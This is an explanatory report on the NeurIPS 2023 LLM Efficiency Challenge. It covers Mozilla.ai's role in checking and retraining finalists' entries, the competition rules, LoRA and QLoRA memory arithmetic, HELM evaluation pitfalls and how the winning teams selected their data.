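# Mozilla.ai and the NeurIPS 2023 Large Language Model Efficiency Challenge

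## What was the challenge, and why did Mozilla.ai take part?

The NeurIPS Large Language Model Efficiency Challenge was a machine-learning competition that ran from July to October 2023. NeurIPS is one of the main yearly machine-learning conferences, and it hosts competitions that researchers propose and run. Each team took an open large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and had at most 24 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU) to make it better at a wide range of tasks. The organisers summarised these rules in the subtitle "1 LLM + 1 GPU + 1 Day".

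Nobody can train a useful language model from scratch in a day on one GPU, so the teams started from a base model, which a company or research group had already trained on general text but not yet to follow instructions. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

Mozilla.ai co-sponsored the competition and checked some of the entries. The company was very young. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had announced it on 22 March 2023 with an initial investment of $30 million. In the launch post, *Introducing Mozilla.ai* (2023), Mozilla said it aimed for a "trustworthy and independent open-source AI ecosystem", and Surman and Draief (2023), in *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*, stressed independence from the technology giants. The first plans were for tools to make generative AI safer and more transparent,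 and for recommendation systems that do not misinform people. They did not include fine-tuning, but the company had no product to sell yet, and John Dickerson, who became chief executive in March 2025, described the early Mozilla.ai as "more of a pure R&D lab" in SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025). Such a lab would naturally join a research competition. The company has since turned to commercial software.

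### The motives

The organisers wanted to address three obstacles to working with language models, which Mozilla.ai restated in *The cost of cutting-edge*. The first was the cost of hardware. A single Nvidia H100, a high-end GPU of the time, could cost more than $30,000, and OpenAI had reportedly spent over $100 million developing GPT-4. The second was secrecy about training methods, which left outsiders unable to reproduce most models. The third was the lack of a standard benchmark for comparing models.

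A benchmark combines a dataset, a task for the model and a method of scoring its answers. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. An evaluation framework is software that loads a model, runs benchmarks on it and reports the scores. The organisers scored the competition with an adapted version of HELM, Stanford University's evaluation framework. Versions of the same benchmark differ slightly between frameworks. According to Mozilla.ai, even extra white space in a question can change a model's answer, so two frameworks can rank the same two models differently.

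The organisers and Mozilla.ai described the competition with slightly different emphases. In the abstract NeurIPS published, the organisers put the cost of hardware first and promised practical methods for cheaper fine-tuning and use of models. In *LLM evaluation at scale with the NeurIPS Large Language Model Efficiency Challenge*, Mozilla.ai started from the difficulty of evaluation and said a primary goal was to find out how people evaluate models in practice.

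That emphasis matched Mozilla.ai's own goals. In *The cost of cutting-edge*, the company argued that people can better own and trust the technology they use if fine-tuning and evaluation are within their reach. It was building tools to help organisations find a suitable open model, fine-tune it on their own data and test the result, so that they would depend less on closed models they cannot control. The competition let Mozilla.ai observe many teams doing this work at once and stress-test its own computing infrastructure. Both posts appeared after the competition, so some of this reasoning may be hindsight.

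### Organisers, sponsors and dates

Researchers at Microsoft Research, Meta, Johns Hopkins University and the University of Washington originally proposed the challenge. The group grew, and Yang and Saroufim credited 13 organisers in their slides about the event, *LLM efficiency challenge*. One was Davide Eynard, whom Mozilla.ai lists as a machine-learning engineer in its review of 2025, *Building in the Open at Mozilla.ai*.

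Mozilla.ai's co-sponsors were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Lambda Labs and Microsoft. AWS and Lambda Labs gave computing time to teams without a suitable GPU. According to the LLM Efficiency Challenge starter kit, AWS offered $500 in credits to each of 25 teams, with priority for the first serious proposals.

The competition ran from 25 July to 25 October 2023. The organisers invited the winners to present their work at a workshop at the NeurIPS conference that December.

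### The rules

The LLM Efficiency Challenge rules page listed the approved base models, which ranged from older, smaller models such as BERT and GPT-2 to Falcon, Mistral, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen. Entrants could choose any size. The rules excluded models that already had instruction training, so the list included T5 but not Flan-T5. The organisers accepted permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2, and also allowed Llama 2's own licence because the community asked for it.

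Teams had to fine-tune a model within a single 24-hour period on one Nvidia card, either an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, or the 40 GB version of the A100, a data-centre card. Because the two cards are not comparable, each had its own track and ranking. *Birbal* (2024), the paper in which the winners of the 4090 track describe their model, lists a limit of three entries per team in each track.

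Each team submitted a Dockerfile, a set of instructions for building a Docker image, which packages code with its dependencies and is meant to run the same way on any machine. The image had to start a small web server, to which HELM would send test questions. The organisers also limited how long a model could take to answer. After the deadline, they would ask the leading teams for their training code and data and repeat the fine-tuning. Mozilla.ai took on part of that work.

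### Which data could teams use?

Accounts conflict on what the rules said about training on text written by other language models. Such text is a cheap source of examples, but some companies forbid customers to train rival models on their models' output.

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and an adviser to the competition, recorded an early version of its rules on training data. In *The NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge Starter Guide*, which Lightning AI published on 10 August 2023, he first listed the machine-written dataset Alpaca-Libre as permitted. An update then reported that the organisers had just excluded it under a policy against all LLM-generated data. Raschka repeated the ban in *Optimizing LLMs From a Dataset Perspective* while the competition was still under way.

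The rules page is more permissive. Its approved list includes Mistral, which came out in late September 2023, so the page as it stands must date from the last month of the competition or later. It sets these conditions:

- Teams could use any open-source dataset. If they made their own, they had to publish it by the time they submitted.
- Teams could use model-written data only if it came from an approved base model whose licence explicitly allowed this.
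- Data from Llama 2 could train only Llama 2, and the dataset had to carry the Llama 2 licence. The page mentions similar terms for Qwen.
- Data from InternLM, which has the permissive Apache 2 licence, could train any model on the approved list.
- Data from ChatGPT was out under all circumstances.

Two teams understood the rule similarly. The *Birbal* (2024) team wrote that entrants should avoid generated content unless the source model's licence explicitly permitted it. Schuurmans and Ginn, in *LLM Fine-tuning Challenge at NeurIPS*, wrote that a team could use data from an approved open model if it generated the data within the time budget.

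The organisers later described the rule more loosely. In *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition*, Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues (2025) wrote that teams could use another LLM to help curate datasets, but could not use data from ChatGPT or GPT-4. Read literally, this would allow text from any other company's closed model, which the rules page did not. Mozilla.ai's account is too strict. One of the questions its staff asked about each entry was whether the dataset was open-source and free of "any data generated with large language models".

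Most likely, the organisers began with a complete ban and later relaxed it, and Mozilla.ai either described the earlier version or abbreviated the rule. The rules page deserves the most weight because entrants had to follow it and it is far more specific than the other sources. The difference could have mattered because a Llama 2 entry trained on Llama 2's own output, if correctly licensed, would satisfy the rules page but fail Mozilla.ai's question as worded.

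### How a model fits on one card

The main technical difficulty was memory. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a "7B" model has about seven billion of them. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up about 14 GB. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight and also stores a gradient for each, which gives the direction in which to change it. The common Adam method keeps two running averages per weight as well. Storing all of this at 16 bits takes 56 GB, more than either card holds. (This and the other sums below are rough arithmetic, not figures from the competition's papers, except where a source is named.) Raschka could not fit full fine-tuning of a 7B model onto one A100 and needed six GPUs.

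LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, needs far fewer resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. Suppose one layer has a weight matrix W with 4096 rows and 4096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to W the product of two thin matrices, B with 4096 rows and r columns, and A with r rows and 4096 columns. The layer computes with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. The person running the training chooses r, which is called the rank. At rank 128, B and A together have 2 × 4096 × 128 numbers, or 1.05 million, about 6% as many as W. At rank 8, they have about 65,500, or 0.4%.

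The share for a whole model can be smaller still, because people often attach LoRA pairs to only some of the matrices. Raschka's example trained 4,194,304 numbers beside 6.7 billion frozen ones, about 0.06%. Rank-8 pairs on two such matrices in each of 32 layers add up to that count. Only these few million numbers need gradients and running averages, which therefore take up almost no memory.

The frozen weights still take up memory. Quantization shrinks them by storing each with fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, seven billion weights take 3.5 GB instead of 14 GB. QLoRA quantizes the frozen weights, usually to 4 bits, and keeps the small added matrices at higher precision.

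Raschka found that fine-tuning a 7B model with 16-bit LoRA used 28.81 GB, which fits on the A100 but not on the 4090. With 4-bit quantization, it used 17.04 GB, which fits on both. The saving of nearly 12 GB is close to the calculated amount. Most of the remaining memory holds intermediate results that the GPU keeps while it processes training examples, and quantizing the weights does little to reduce these. Processing fewer examples at once reduces them but slows training.

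The same method can fine-tune a much larger model on the larger card. Park, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge*, used QLoRA to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a single 40 GB A100. Storing the weights at 4 bits instead of 16 reduces them from 140 GB to about 35 GB, which leaves roughly 5 GB for everything else.

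Schuurmans and Ginn tested how quantization affects accuracy by comparing 4-bit and 8-bit versions when running a model rather than training it. The 4-bit version needed 40–50% less memory, but its MMLU accuracy was 0.497, against 0.655 for the 8-bit version. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the scores were 0.333 and 0.889. The TruthfulQA result is weak evidence because those scores are exactly what three and eight correct answers out of nine would give, so the sample may have been tiny. The MMLU drop is large enough to suggest that a team could lose a good deal of accuracy by compressing a model carelessly.

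### Scale and cost

The competition drew more interest than its organisers had planned for. Saroufim and colleagues counted 182 registered teams and 225 submissions across the two tracks. More than 1,400 people joined the competition's Discord server, where they could ask the organisers about the rules. They could also send a trial entry to a bot, which ran it on a sample of the published test tasks. The bot completed over 700 evaluations, and some teams used it to develop their entries without a GPU of their own.

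The organisers estimated that a training run would cost about $7 on a 4090 and $20 on an A100. That is the price of 20 hours at $0.35 and $1 an hour, the rates on Vast.ai, a marketplace for rented GPUs. Most of the top entries took 15 to 20 hours to train. Two took only about two hours, which would cost $2 or less at the same rates.

These prices cover only the final run. The 24-hour limit did not apply to the experiments a team ran to develop its recipe, and those could cost far more. Schuurmans and Ginn tested base models, datasets and settings on a rented cluster, where an A100 cost them €3.47 an hour, over three times the organisers' assumed rate. Their whole project cost just under €2,500, and their entry placed 11th on the public leaderboard of the 4090 track.

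## What did Mozilla.ai do, and what went wrong in practice?

Mozilla.ai's main work began after the deadline, when the shortlisted teams had to send the organisers another Dockerfile to reproduce their fine-tuning. According to its post *LLM evaluation at scale with the NeurIPS Large Language Model Efficiency Challenge*, its staff took the finalists' code, checked the entries against the rules, retrained some of the models, tested them and passed them back to the organisers.

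### Checking the rules

The staff inspected entries by hand and asked four questions about each:

- Did the team start from an approved base model, without instruction training?
- Did the Dockerfiles and the rest of the infrastructure work?
- Was the fine-tuning dataset open-source and free of text from language models?
- Did the team train on the test set?

The question about data was stricter than the published rules. The question about the test set is harder to interpret, because Mozilla.ai also wrote that training on HELM data was acceptable. It reasoned, mistakenly, that the second evaluation stage used a previously unpublished dataset. Yang and Saroufim list the closed tasks as ETHICS, MATH, SAMSum and corr2cause. All four were already public benchmarks, although the organisers had kept their choice of tasks secret.

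A team could therefore have trained on closed test questions by accident if a large public dataset included them. To rule this out, someone would have had to compare each team's training data with those four benchmarks. Mozilla.ai does not describe how its staff looked for overlap.

### Repeating the training

On the LLM Efficiency Challenge rules page, the organisers promised to repeat the work of the top three teams in each track. Saroufim and colleagues report that ten teams per track ended up reaching the second round, and that all of them had to share their training code. Mozilla.ai retrained a "subset" from both tracks but does not say how many. At the usual 15 to 20 hours per run, one GPU could complete roughly eight to eleven runs in a week. Mozilla.ai ran several jobs in parallel and finished in about a week.

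Each rerun had to produce a valid checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. Mozilla.ai planned to put the results in public repositories on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, and some of them are probably still there. The competition's Hugging Face page lists four models with what look like entrants' usernames in their titles, last updated on 18 and 19 November 2023. Aaron Gonzales, one of the competition's organisers, has two more on a personal profile, *aaron gonzales*, both dated 17 November. The dates fit Mozilla.ai's account that it did the work in November, but neither page mentions the company.

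The staff then ran HELM on the retrained models before handing them over. These tests did not decide the ranking, and other people produced the official scores. According to Mozilla.ai, the Discord bot, which accepted up to three submissions a day, handled the first evaluation stage, and the organisers from PyTorch and Microsoft Research handled the second. Saroufim and colleagues describe the division slightly differently, saying that the bot gave teams trial scores and the organisers scored the final submissions on the open tasks after the deadline.

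Mozilla.ai probably used its own HELM runs mainly to check that a retrained model would load and answer. The sample command in its post caps each test at ten questions, far too few to distinguish models of similar quality.

### The set-up

Mozilla.ai rented its GPUs from CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, and managed its jobs with Kubernetes, software that runs packaged programs across a group of machines. Kubernetes runs these programs in pods. Each pod holds one or more containers, which are running copies of Docker images, and lets them share storage and a network connection.

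To test a model, the staff started two pods. One had GPUs, loaded the model and ran the entry's web server. The other had only CPUs and ran HELM, which sent questions to the first pod over HTTP. Using separate pods kept HELM off the expensive GPUs and let HELM and the entry use conflicting versions of the same library. One team had built HELM into its model server, so Mozilla.ai's staff had to separate them.

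Storage outside the pods held models and other large files. The staff had to enlarge it because these files kept growing. The staff used a variation of the same set-up for fine-tuning.

### The path of one MMLU question

The organisers published a file of test settings in their starter kit, LLM Efficiency Challenge's *Neurips 1 LLM 1 GPU Challenge*. It specifies 600 questions, of which 216 come from MMLU. These cover 55 subjects, with three to six questions in each. (The file allots nine questions to TruthfulQA, which would explain why Schuurmans and Ginn's scores on that test looked like ninths.)

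Anatomy has four questions. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper that introduced HELM, print an example from this subject. It asks for the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state, and the options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. In Mozilla.ai's set-up, such a question would go through these steps:

1. HELM finds the anatomy entry in the settings file and downloads the questions.
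2. HELM assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. It opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about anatomy. Five other anatomy questions follow, each with its options and the correct letter. The test question comes last and ends with the word "Answer:" and a blank.
3. HELM sends the prompt to the model's pod with two settings. A temperature of zero makes the model choose its most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. A limit of one token, meaning a word or piece of a word, leaves room only for a letter.
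4. The web server converts the prompt into tokens, runs the model and returns the token it chose, along with that token's probability.
5. HELM compares the letter with the answer key. "D", for homeostasis, earns a point.

HELM then averages the points for the subject. With four questions, a model's accuracy in anatomy can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

In a five-shot test, the prompt contains five worked examples and the model answers once. Mozilla.ai's post wrongly describes the model as being "given 5 chances in a few-shot setting" to produce the correct answer. Liang and colleagues confirm that HELM uses five examples by default, or fewer if five do not fit. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, adds that MMLU originally came with a fixed five-example prompt, which evaluators generally still use.

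The error changes what a score means. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. With five independent guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (3/4)⁵, or about 76%, so a model guessing at random on anatomy questions would look well informed. At temperature zero, extra attempts would not normally help, since the model would give the same answer each time.

The worked examples help because they give a base model a pattern to continue. On almost every task Liang and colleagues tried, models did clearly better with one example in the prompt than with none, and some had scored 0% without an example. Adding more examples did not consistently improve results.

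The way an evaluator presents the options can matter even more. HELM can show them all together, as in the anatomy question, or present each one separately and choose the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Liang and colleagues tried both methods on OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice benchmark. With separate options, Meta's OPT scored 44.6% and an early Anthropic model 44.4%. With the options together, OPT fell to 30.9% and the Anthropic model rose to 69.6%. An evaluator could have reported a near tie or a gap of almost 39 points for the same models and questions. This strongly supports Mozilla.ai's complaint that scores from different frameworks are hard to compare.

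### Dockerfiles that did not build

Saroufim and colleagues found that more than half of the submitted Dockerfiles did not build, which was the most common practical failure.

Each time someone builds an image from a Dockerfile, the computer downloads the listed software again. If the file names a library without a version number (an "unpinned dependency"), the build normally fetches the newest release. The problem was usually with PEFT and Transformers, two Hugging Face libraries for fine-tuning and running models, whose newer releases broke existing code. An entry could therefore work on the day its team submitted it and fail a few weeks later.

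Entries had other problems besides unpinned libraries. Some compiled GPU code such as Flash Attention from scratch, which took so long that the build timed out. Others pointed to weights or datasets that existed only on the team's own computer, and some contained subtle numerical errors. Saroufim and colleagues attribute much of this to teams developing their training code outside Docker and packaging it afterwards, sometimes without testing the result. The organisers spent considerable effort on repairs.

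Their own examples may have contributed. One sample Dockerfile in the LLM Efficiency Challenge starter kit specifies the version of PyTorch, the main machine-learning library, but installs five other packages without specifying versions. Another has a line where the team can fill in its Hugging Face access token, which works like a password. Saroufim and colleagues report that entrants accidentally sent them Hugging Face keys, which they had to remove before publishing the entries. It seems plausible that some of those teams had filled in that line.

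Mozilla.ai drew a similar lesson, writing that reproducing machine-learning work is extremely hard "even with frozen Docker images". Yang and Saroufim also told the NeurIPS workshop that Docker and pip, the standard installer for Python packages, are not a very reproducible combination. The word "frozen" is misleading, though, because it describes a finished image, which already contains its libraries, and not a Dockerfile, which installs them when the image is built. Most of the failures the organisers counted are evidence against Dockerfiles with unpinned versions, and teams could have avoided many of them by pinning every version or supplying finished images.

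Images could also cause problems after they were built. One that Mozilla.ai handled took up 100 GB because it contained several versions of the training data. According to the rules page, the organisers' machines had 500 GB of disk space, so this image would have filled a fifth of it. Mozilla.ai does not report how it dealt with the image. The usual remedy is to leave the data out and download it when training starts, much as the starter kit instructed teams to do with model weights.

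The organisers' figure is a better guide to how common such failures were, because the organisers handled all the submissions. Mozilla.ai worked with finalists and gives examples but no counts.

### Lost checkpoints and a fragile test framework

Mozilla.ai's own set-up also caused problems. Kubernetes suits web services, in which a failed pod can restart without saved data. At first, Mozilla.ai saved training checkpoints inside the pod, so they disappeared if it failed or restarted. Without them, a job of 15 hours or more that restarted in its fourteenth hour would exceed the 24 hours that the rules allowed. The staff solved the problem by saving checkpoints to shared storage, from which a new pod could resume training.

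HELM caused different problems because its pip releases did not match the main version of the code on GitHub, which its developers were also changing. Entrants who followed the starter kit installed HELM directly from GitHub with no version specified, so two people who did this in different weeks could test the same model with different code.

One evaluation stopped halfway through a test of news summarization because HELM fetched the articles from an outside server that was down. (The error message shows a limit of nine articles, the same as in the organisers' 600-question file, so Mozilla.ai was probably running that file.) HELM's developers soon fixed the fault, but only in a new version. Mozilla.ai had pinned the old one, so its staff had to change the requirement and rebuild their Docker image. Pinning protects an evaluation from changes in the code, but the evaluator also needs a copy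 of the data in case an outside server goes down.

HELM also lacked the error handling that a long series of runs requires. The staff tried workarounds that included rewriting it as a web server. Eventually they packaged HELM in its own Docker image, deployed it alongside the training jobs and saved partial results to shared storage, so that a crash no longer erased completed tests. For its internal work, the company settled on a different framework, lm-evaluation-harness, and later built lm-buddy, a library for running fine-tuning and evaluation jobs.

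### How good is the evidence for Mozilla.ai's role?

Almost all of the detail comes from Mozilla.ai. *Evaluating LLM models at scale*, from its parent organisation, Mozilla, also credits it with "a key role" in evaluating the results, but that piece summarises Mozilla.ai's own post and adds no independent support.

The organisers' paper gives much less detail. Saroufim and colleagues write that "a member of the organizing team" manually ran all the training and data code that the second-round teams provided. They acknowledge computing grants from AWS and Lambda Labs but never mention Mozilla.ai. Boykis, Gonzales and Eynard, the three people most likely to connect the company with the competition, are not among the paper's 14 authors.

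All three appear among the 13 organisers in Yang and Saroufim's slides from December 2023. Davide Eynard is the Mozilla.ai engineer mentioned earlier. *Award celemony and open floor discussion* (2023), the conference's page for the award session, lists Vicki Boykis on the panel with Yang, Saroufim and two other organisers, but gives no affiliations. Boykis describes having worked on language models and their infrastructure at Mozilla.ai, but gives no dates. *Vicki Boykis* (2023), a speaker biography for PyData Amsterdam in September 2023, still gives Duo Security as the employer. Boykis therefore probably joined Mozilla.ai that autumn and represented it at the award session, but no dated source confirms this. The evidence linking Gonzales to Mozilla.ai is weaker, as the Hugging Face profile lists three other organisations and not Mozilla.ai.

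The two accounts of the reruns are compatible if the unnamed organiser worked for Mozilla.ai, except on how much was rerun. Saroufim and colleagues write that the organiser reran all the finalists' code, while Mozilla.ai claims only a subset. Mozilla.ai very likely retrained some of the finalists' models, because its post includes the kind of detail that comes from doing the work, including an error message, and the models on Hugging Face date from the right weeks. It is much less clear how many entries it handled and who reran the rest.

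## Do the results bear out Mozilla.ai's lessons about models?

Mozilla.ai also drew lessons about models and data from the entries it handled. In *LLM evaluation at scale with the NeurIPS Large Language Model Efficiency Challenge*, it wrote that manually selecting training data had been extremely important, that Alibaba's Qwen was "an extremely resilient model", and that every team had tried to build a model that could handle unseen tasks. In *The cost of cutting-edge*, it reported that the highest-scoring teams reached about 68–70% on MMLU. The leading entries' scores can be used to check these statements.

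### How the scoring worked

The organisers scored entries on the open tasks, which they had published in advance, and on the secret closed tasks. For each task, HELM recorded one or more measures, such as accuracy on the original questions and accuracy on versions with typing errors. The organisers then calculated the share of rival entries a model beat on each measure, and averaged these shares to get the model's mean win rate for that task.

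A win rate therefore depends on the competition. Birbal, the model that won the 4090 track, answered 74% of questions correctly on BBQ, a test of social bias, but its win rate there was only 0.25 because most of the other finalists did better. (Most of the win rates on single-measure tasks are multiples of an eighth or a sixteenth, so each finalist probably faced eight others. Birbal would have beaten two of them on BBQ.)

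To combine the tasks, the organisers used a geometric mean, which multiplies n win rates together and takes the nth root:

score = (w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ)^(1/n)

A single very low win rate reduces a geometric mean far more than it reduces an ordinary average, so this method favours all-round models. The final score was one third of the open score plus two thirds of the closed score. For Birbal, the calculation goes as follows:

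- **Open tasks:** The win rates were 0.42 on MMLU, 0.75 on TruthfulQA, 0.75 on BIG-bench (a large collection of varied tasks), 0.62 on GSM8K (school maths problems) and 0.25 on BBQ. Their product is 0.037, and its fifth root is 0.52.
- **Closed tasks:** The win rates were 0.38 on SAMSum (summaries of chats), 0.87 on corr2cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations), 0.75 on MATH (competition maths) and 0.55 on ETHICS (moral judgements). Their product is 0.136, and its fourth root is 0.61.
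- **Final score:** (0.52 + 2 × 0.61) / 3 = 0.58.

Yang and Saroufim also list CNN/DailyMail, a news-summarization benchmark, as an open task, but the published open score comes out correctly without it.

The runner-up, based on Qwen-14B, beat Birbal on the open tasks by 0.63 to 0.52, but it scored only 0.32 on the closed tasks and finished with 0.42 overall. Closed tasks counted double, but Birbal would also have won with equal weights. The runner-up would have come first only if the open tasks had counted for more than about 73% of the total.

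The geometric mean did affect second place. The third entry scored 0% on both BIG-bench and GSM8K, which reduced its open score to 0.21 and its final score to 0.38. With ordinary averages, it would have nearly tied the runner-up at about 0.45. The zeros probably came from a formatting fault, since the same base model scored 33% on GSM8K without fine-tuning.

Mozilla.ai's post gives the formula as a plain product, without the root. The LLM Efficiency Challenge rules page also omits the root, although it calls the score a geometric mean, so Mozilla.ai probably copied the formula from there. Saroufim and colleagues give the full formula. Omitting the root does not change the order within one set of tasks, but it distorts the final sum, because a product of five fractions tends to be smaller than a product of four. The top three would have finished in the same order either way.

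The paper *Birbal* describes the result as a 35% improvement over the runner-up. That figure roughly matches the ratio between the two final scores, which measure how often each model beat its rivals. It does not mean that Birbal answered 35% more questions correctly. The accuracy figures below, from the same paper, show the differences better. The second column of figures is for Birbal's base model, Mistral-7B, before fine-tuning.

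| Task | Birbal (1st) | Untuned Mistral-7B | Runner-up (Qwen-14B) | 3rd (Mistral-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open** | | | | |
| MMLU | 63% | 64% | 69% | 64% |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 56% | 52% | 57% |
| BIG-bench | 33% | 29% | 38% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 44% | 33% | 57% | 0% |
| BBQ | 74% | 80% | 85% | 93% |
| **Closed** | | | | |
| corr2cause | 61% | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| MATH | 12% | 2% | 7% | 5% |
| ETHICS: virtue | 89% | 68% | 77% | 74% |
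| ETHICS: utilitarianism | 72% | 61% | 55% | 56% |
| ETHICS: justice | 68% | 69% | 68% | 70% |
| ETHICS: deontology | 63% | 64% | 58% | 60% |
| ETHICS: commonsense | 41% | 51% | 52% | 49% |

### Did data selection matter?

Both winners spent most of their effort on data. Team Upaya, which built Birbal, had little experience of optimising hardware and concentrated on assembling good examples. It estimated that in 24 hours it could make three passes over 200,000 examples, two over 400,000 or one over 700,000. It entered a model for each option, and the 200,000-example version won.

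About half of those examples came from Natural Instructions, a collection of more than 1,600 tasks with written instructions. The team chose them in several steps:

1. It reduced the collection to 463 tasks. It dropped tasks that were not in English, tasks taken from MMLU, and tasks such as labelling parts of speech, which it thought most language models already did well.
2. It sorted the remaining tasks by hand into those with one exact answer and those that call for free text.
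3. It ran the untuned Mistral-7B on them to find its weaknesses.
4. Among the exact-answer tasks, it discarded those with very low accuracy, which might be too hard to learn in a day. It then took more examples from the tasks where the model was weaker.
5. Among the free-text tasks, it sampled 40% of the examples on which the model's answer had least in common with the reference text, and 10% of the others.
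6. It drew 50,000 examples at random from each of the two resulting pools.

The other half included 50,000 maths problems from MathInstruct and 25,000 examples from Open-Platypus, a dataset that leans towards science and logic. The team added 30,000 examples from the training portions of three benchmarks in HELM, and 1,000 carefully written examples from the LIMA dataset. The team limited its use of HELM data because it expected the hidden tasks to be different. Fine-tuning took 16 hours with 4-bit QLoRA at rank 128.

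Percent Technology (百分点科技), a Chinese data company, won the A100 track. It fine-tuned Qwen-14B and three Llama models on its own data, compared the results, and chose Qwen for its scores and speed. It then went through five versions of its dataset. One early version would have taken 30 hours to train on, and a later one removed all text written by language models.

The final mixture combined general instruction data with samples from several benchmarks and ten copies of LIMA. The company's slides give its size as 24K, but the team's Hugging Face page, Percent-BFD, lists a dataset with 247,000 rows, so the slide is probably missing a digit. In Xebia's *Winning Recipe for Finetuning LLMs*, Jetze Schuurmans, another entrant, also gives 247,000 and notes that the team used no quantization. At 16 bits, Qwen-14B's weights took up about 28 GB, leaving about 12 GB of the A100's memory for everything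 else. To save memory, the team applied LoRA at rank 8 to only two kinds of matrix. It made a single pass over the data.

The organisers, Saroufim and colleagues, agree with Mozilla.ai here. They call data curation essential and note that none of the top teams wrote custom fine-tuning code. But they write that most teams focused on settings and datasets, so care over data cannot by itself explain why two of them won.

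Park and colleagues, for instance, tested eight mixtures of data, removed near-duplicate examples, and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was far larger than either winner's model. They came 7th of 33 teams on the open tasks and 11th of 17 on the closed ones.

Nobody seems to have trained the same model on an equal number of randomly drawn examples, which would be the most direct test. Upaya's three models differed in both the amount of data and the number of passes over it, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. The 700,000-example version did better than the winner on GSM8K (56% against 44%) and worse on TruthfulQA (46% against 59%). The number of passes can matter a great deal. When Park and colleagues made a second pass over the same data, their model's TruthfulQA score fell from 76% to 54% on 50 questions.

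Mozilla.ai's lesson is good practical advice, and the winners' accounts support it. It is still unknown how much of their success came from careful selection and how much came from the base model or the training settings.

### Was Qwen resilient?

Mozilla.ai did not define "resilient". If it meant that Qwen was a strong base model, the results support the claim. Qwen-14B won the A100 track, and in the 4090 track it had the best open score of the top three.

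If the word meant that Qwen held up well on unfamiliar tasks, the 4090 results are evidence against it. The Qwen entry had the lowest closed score of the top three, 0.32, while the two entries based on Mistral-7B, a model half the size, scored 0.61 and 0.47. Mozilla.ai praised Mistral less strongly, for "fairly good, general performance", although the first- and third-placed models were based on it.

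These results are not a fair test of the base models, since each team also chose its own data and settings. The runner-up may also have done worse because it had to fit a larger model onto the smaller card. Qwen-14B's 16-bit weights take up 28 GB and the 4090 has only 24 GB of memory, so the team must have compressed the weights or moved some of them off the GPU.

Mozilla.ai also wrote that many entrants used Llama 2 and only "a few" used Qwen. Saroufim and colleagues name Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B as the three most popular base models across all the submissions. Mozilla.ai may have generalised from the finalists it handled.

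### The MMLU comparison

The claim that the highest-scoring teams reached 68–70% on MMLU fits the runner-up in the 4090 track, at 69%, but not the winner, at 63%, or the third-placed entry, at 64%. Park and colleagues recorded between 69% and 73% for their various mixtures, but on only 17 of the 57 subjects, and their entry did not finish near the top. The claim is accurate only if "highest-scoring" means highest on MMLU rather than in the competition.

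MMLU is also a poor measure of what the teams achieved, because it mostly tests knowledge that a model acquires in its original training. Birbal scored one point lower than untuned Mistral-7B, a difference too small to mean much, so a day of fine-tuning had essentially no effect on performance on this test. Mozilla.ai compared the teams' 68–70% with the 90% that Google reported for Gemini Ultra in December 2023. That gap is mainly due to the base models and is little evidence of how much a team can do with one GPU.

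Fine-tuning made a clear difference elsewhere. Birbal gained 11 points on GSM8K, 10 on MATH and 15 on corr2cause. The maths gains are unsurprising, given the 50,000 maths problems in its training data. The corr2cause gain is more impressive, because the team did not know that this task would be in the test. Birbal also lost 6 points on BBQ and 10 on the commonsense part of ETHICS. These mixed results are more useful than an MMLU score for deciding whether to fine-tune a model.

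### Did teams prepare for unseen tasks?

Upaya matches Mozilla.ai's description well. The A100 winner is a less obvious fit, because its training data included samples from five of the six open benchmarks, all except BBQ. The two winners seem to have understood the rules differently, since the *Birbal* paper states that the competition did not allow MMLU data, while 百分点科技 trained on a sample of it. The company's slides don't show whether its benchmark questions came from training or test portions. Saroufim and colleagues report that reruns of the finalists' code revealed no cheating.

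Saroufim and colleagues, who organised the competition, also describe overfitting as a common failure. Many entries had adapted so closely to the open tasks that they did poorly on others, and on some closed tasks they scored at about chance level. Mozilla.ai's description is wrong about the results, though it could still be true of what teams intended, and it dealt mostly with entries that had survived the earlier rounds.

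A chance-level score doesn't prove overfitting, though. Corr2cause questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should score around 50%. The runner-up got 47% and the third-placed entry 50%, but untuned Mistral-7B got only 46%, so the third-placed entry, at least, had no ability on this task to lose. A score below the base model's is better evidence that fine-tuning did harm, and even the winner scored 41% on commonsense ethics, down from its base model's 51%.

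### Why did open scores predict so little?

Birbal came 20th of 57 submissions on the open tasks used in the first round of the 4090 track, then first on the closed tasks. In both the 4090 and A100 tracks, an entry's open score was almost no guide to its closed score. Saroufim and colleagues found a correlation between the two scores of −0.08 for the 4090 track and 0.18 for the A100 track, where 1 would mean that the scores rise together perfectly and 0 that they have no linear relationship.

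They offer two explanations for the low correlation. The entries may have overfitted to the open tasks, or the two sets of tasks may measure different skills. The abstract of their paper mentions only overfitting, which is a stronger claim than their analysis supports. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing every entry on new questions of the same kind as the open tasks. An overfitted model would do worse on them, while a model that merely lacked the skills for the closed tasks would do about as well as before. The organisers had no such questions, and they do not report how each base model scored before fine-tuning.

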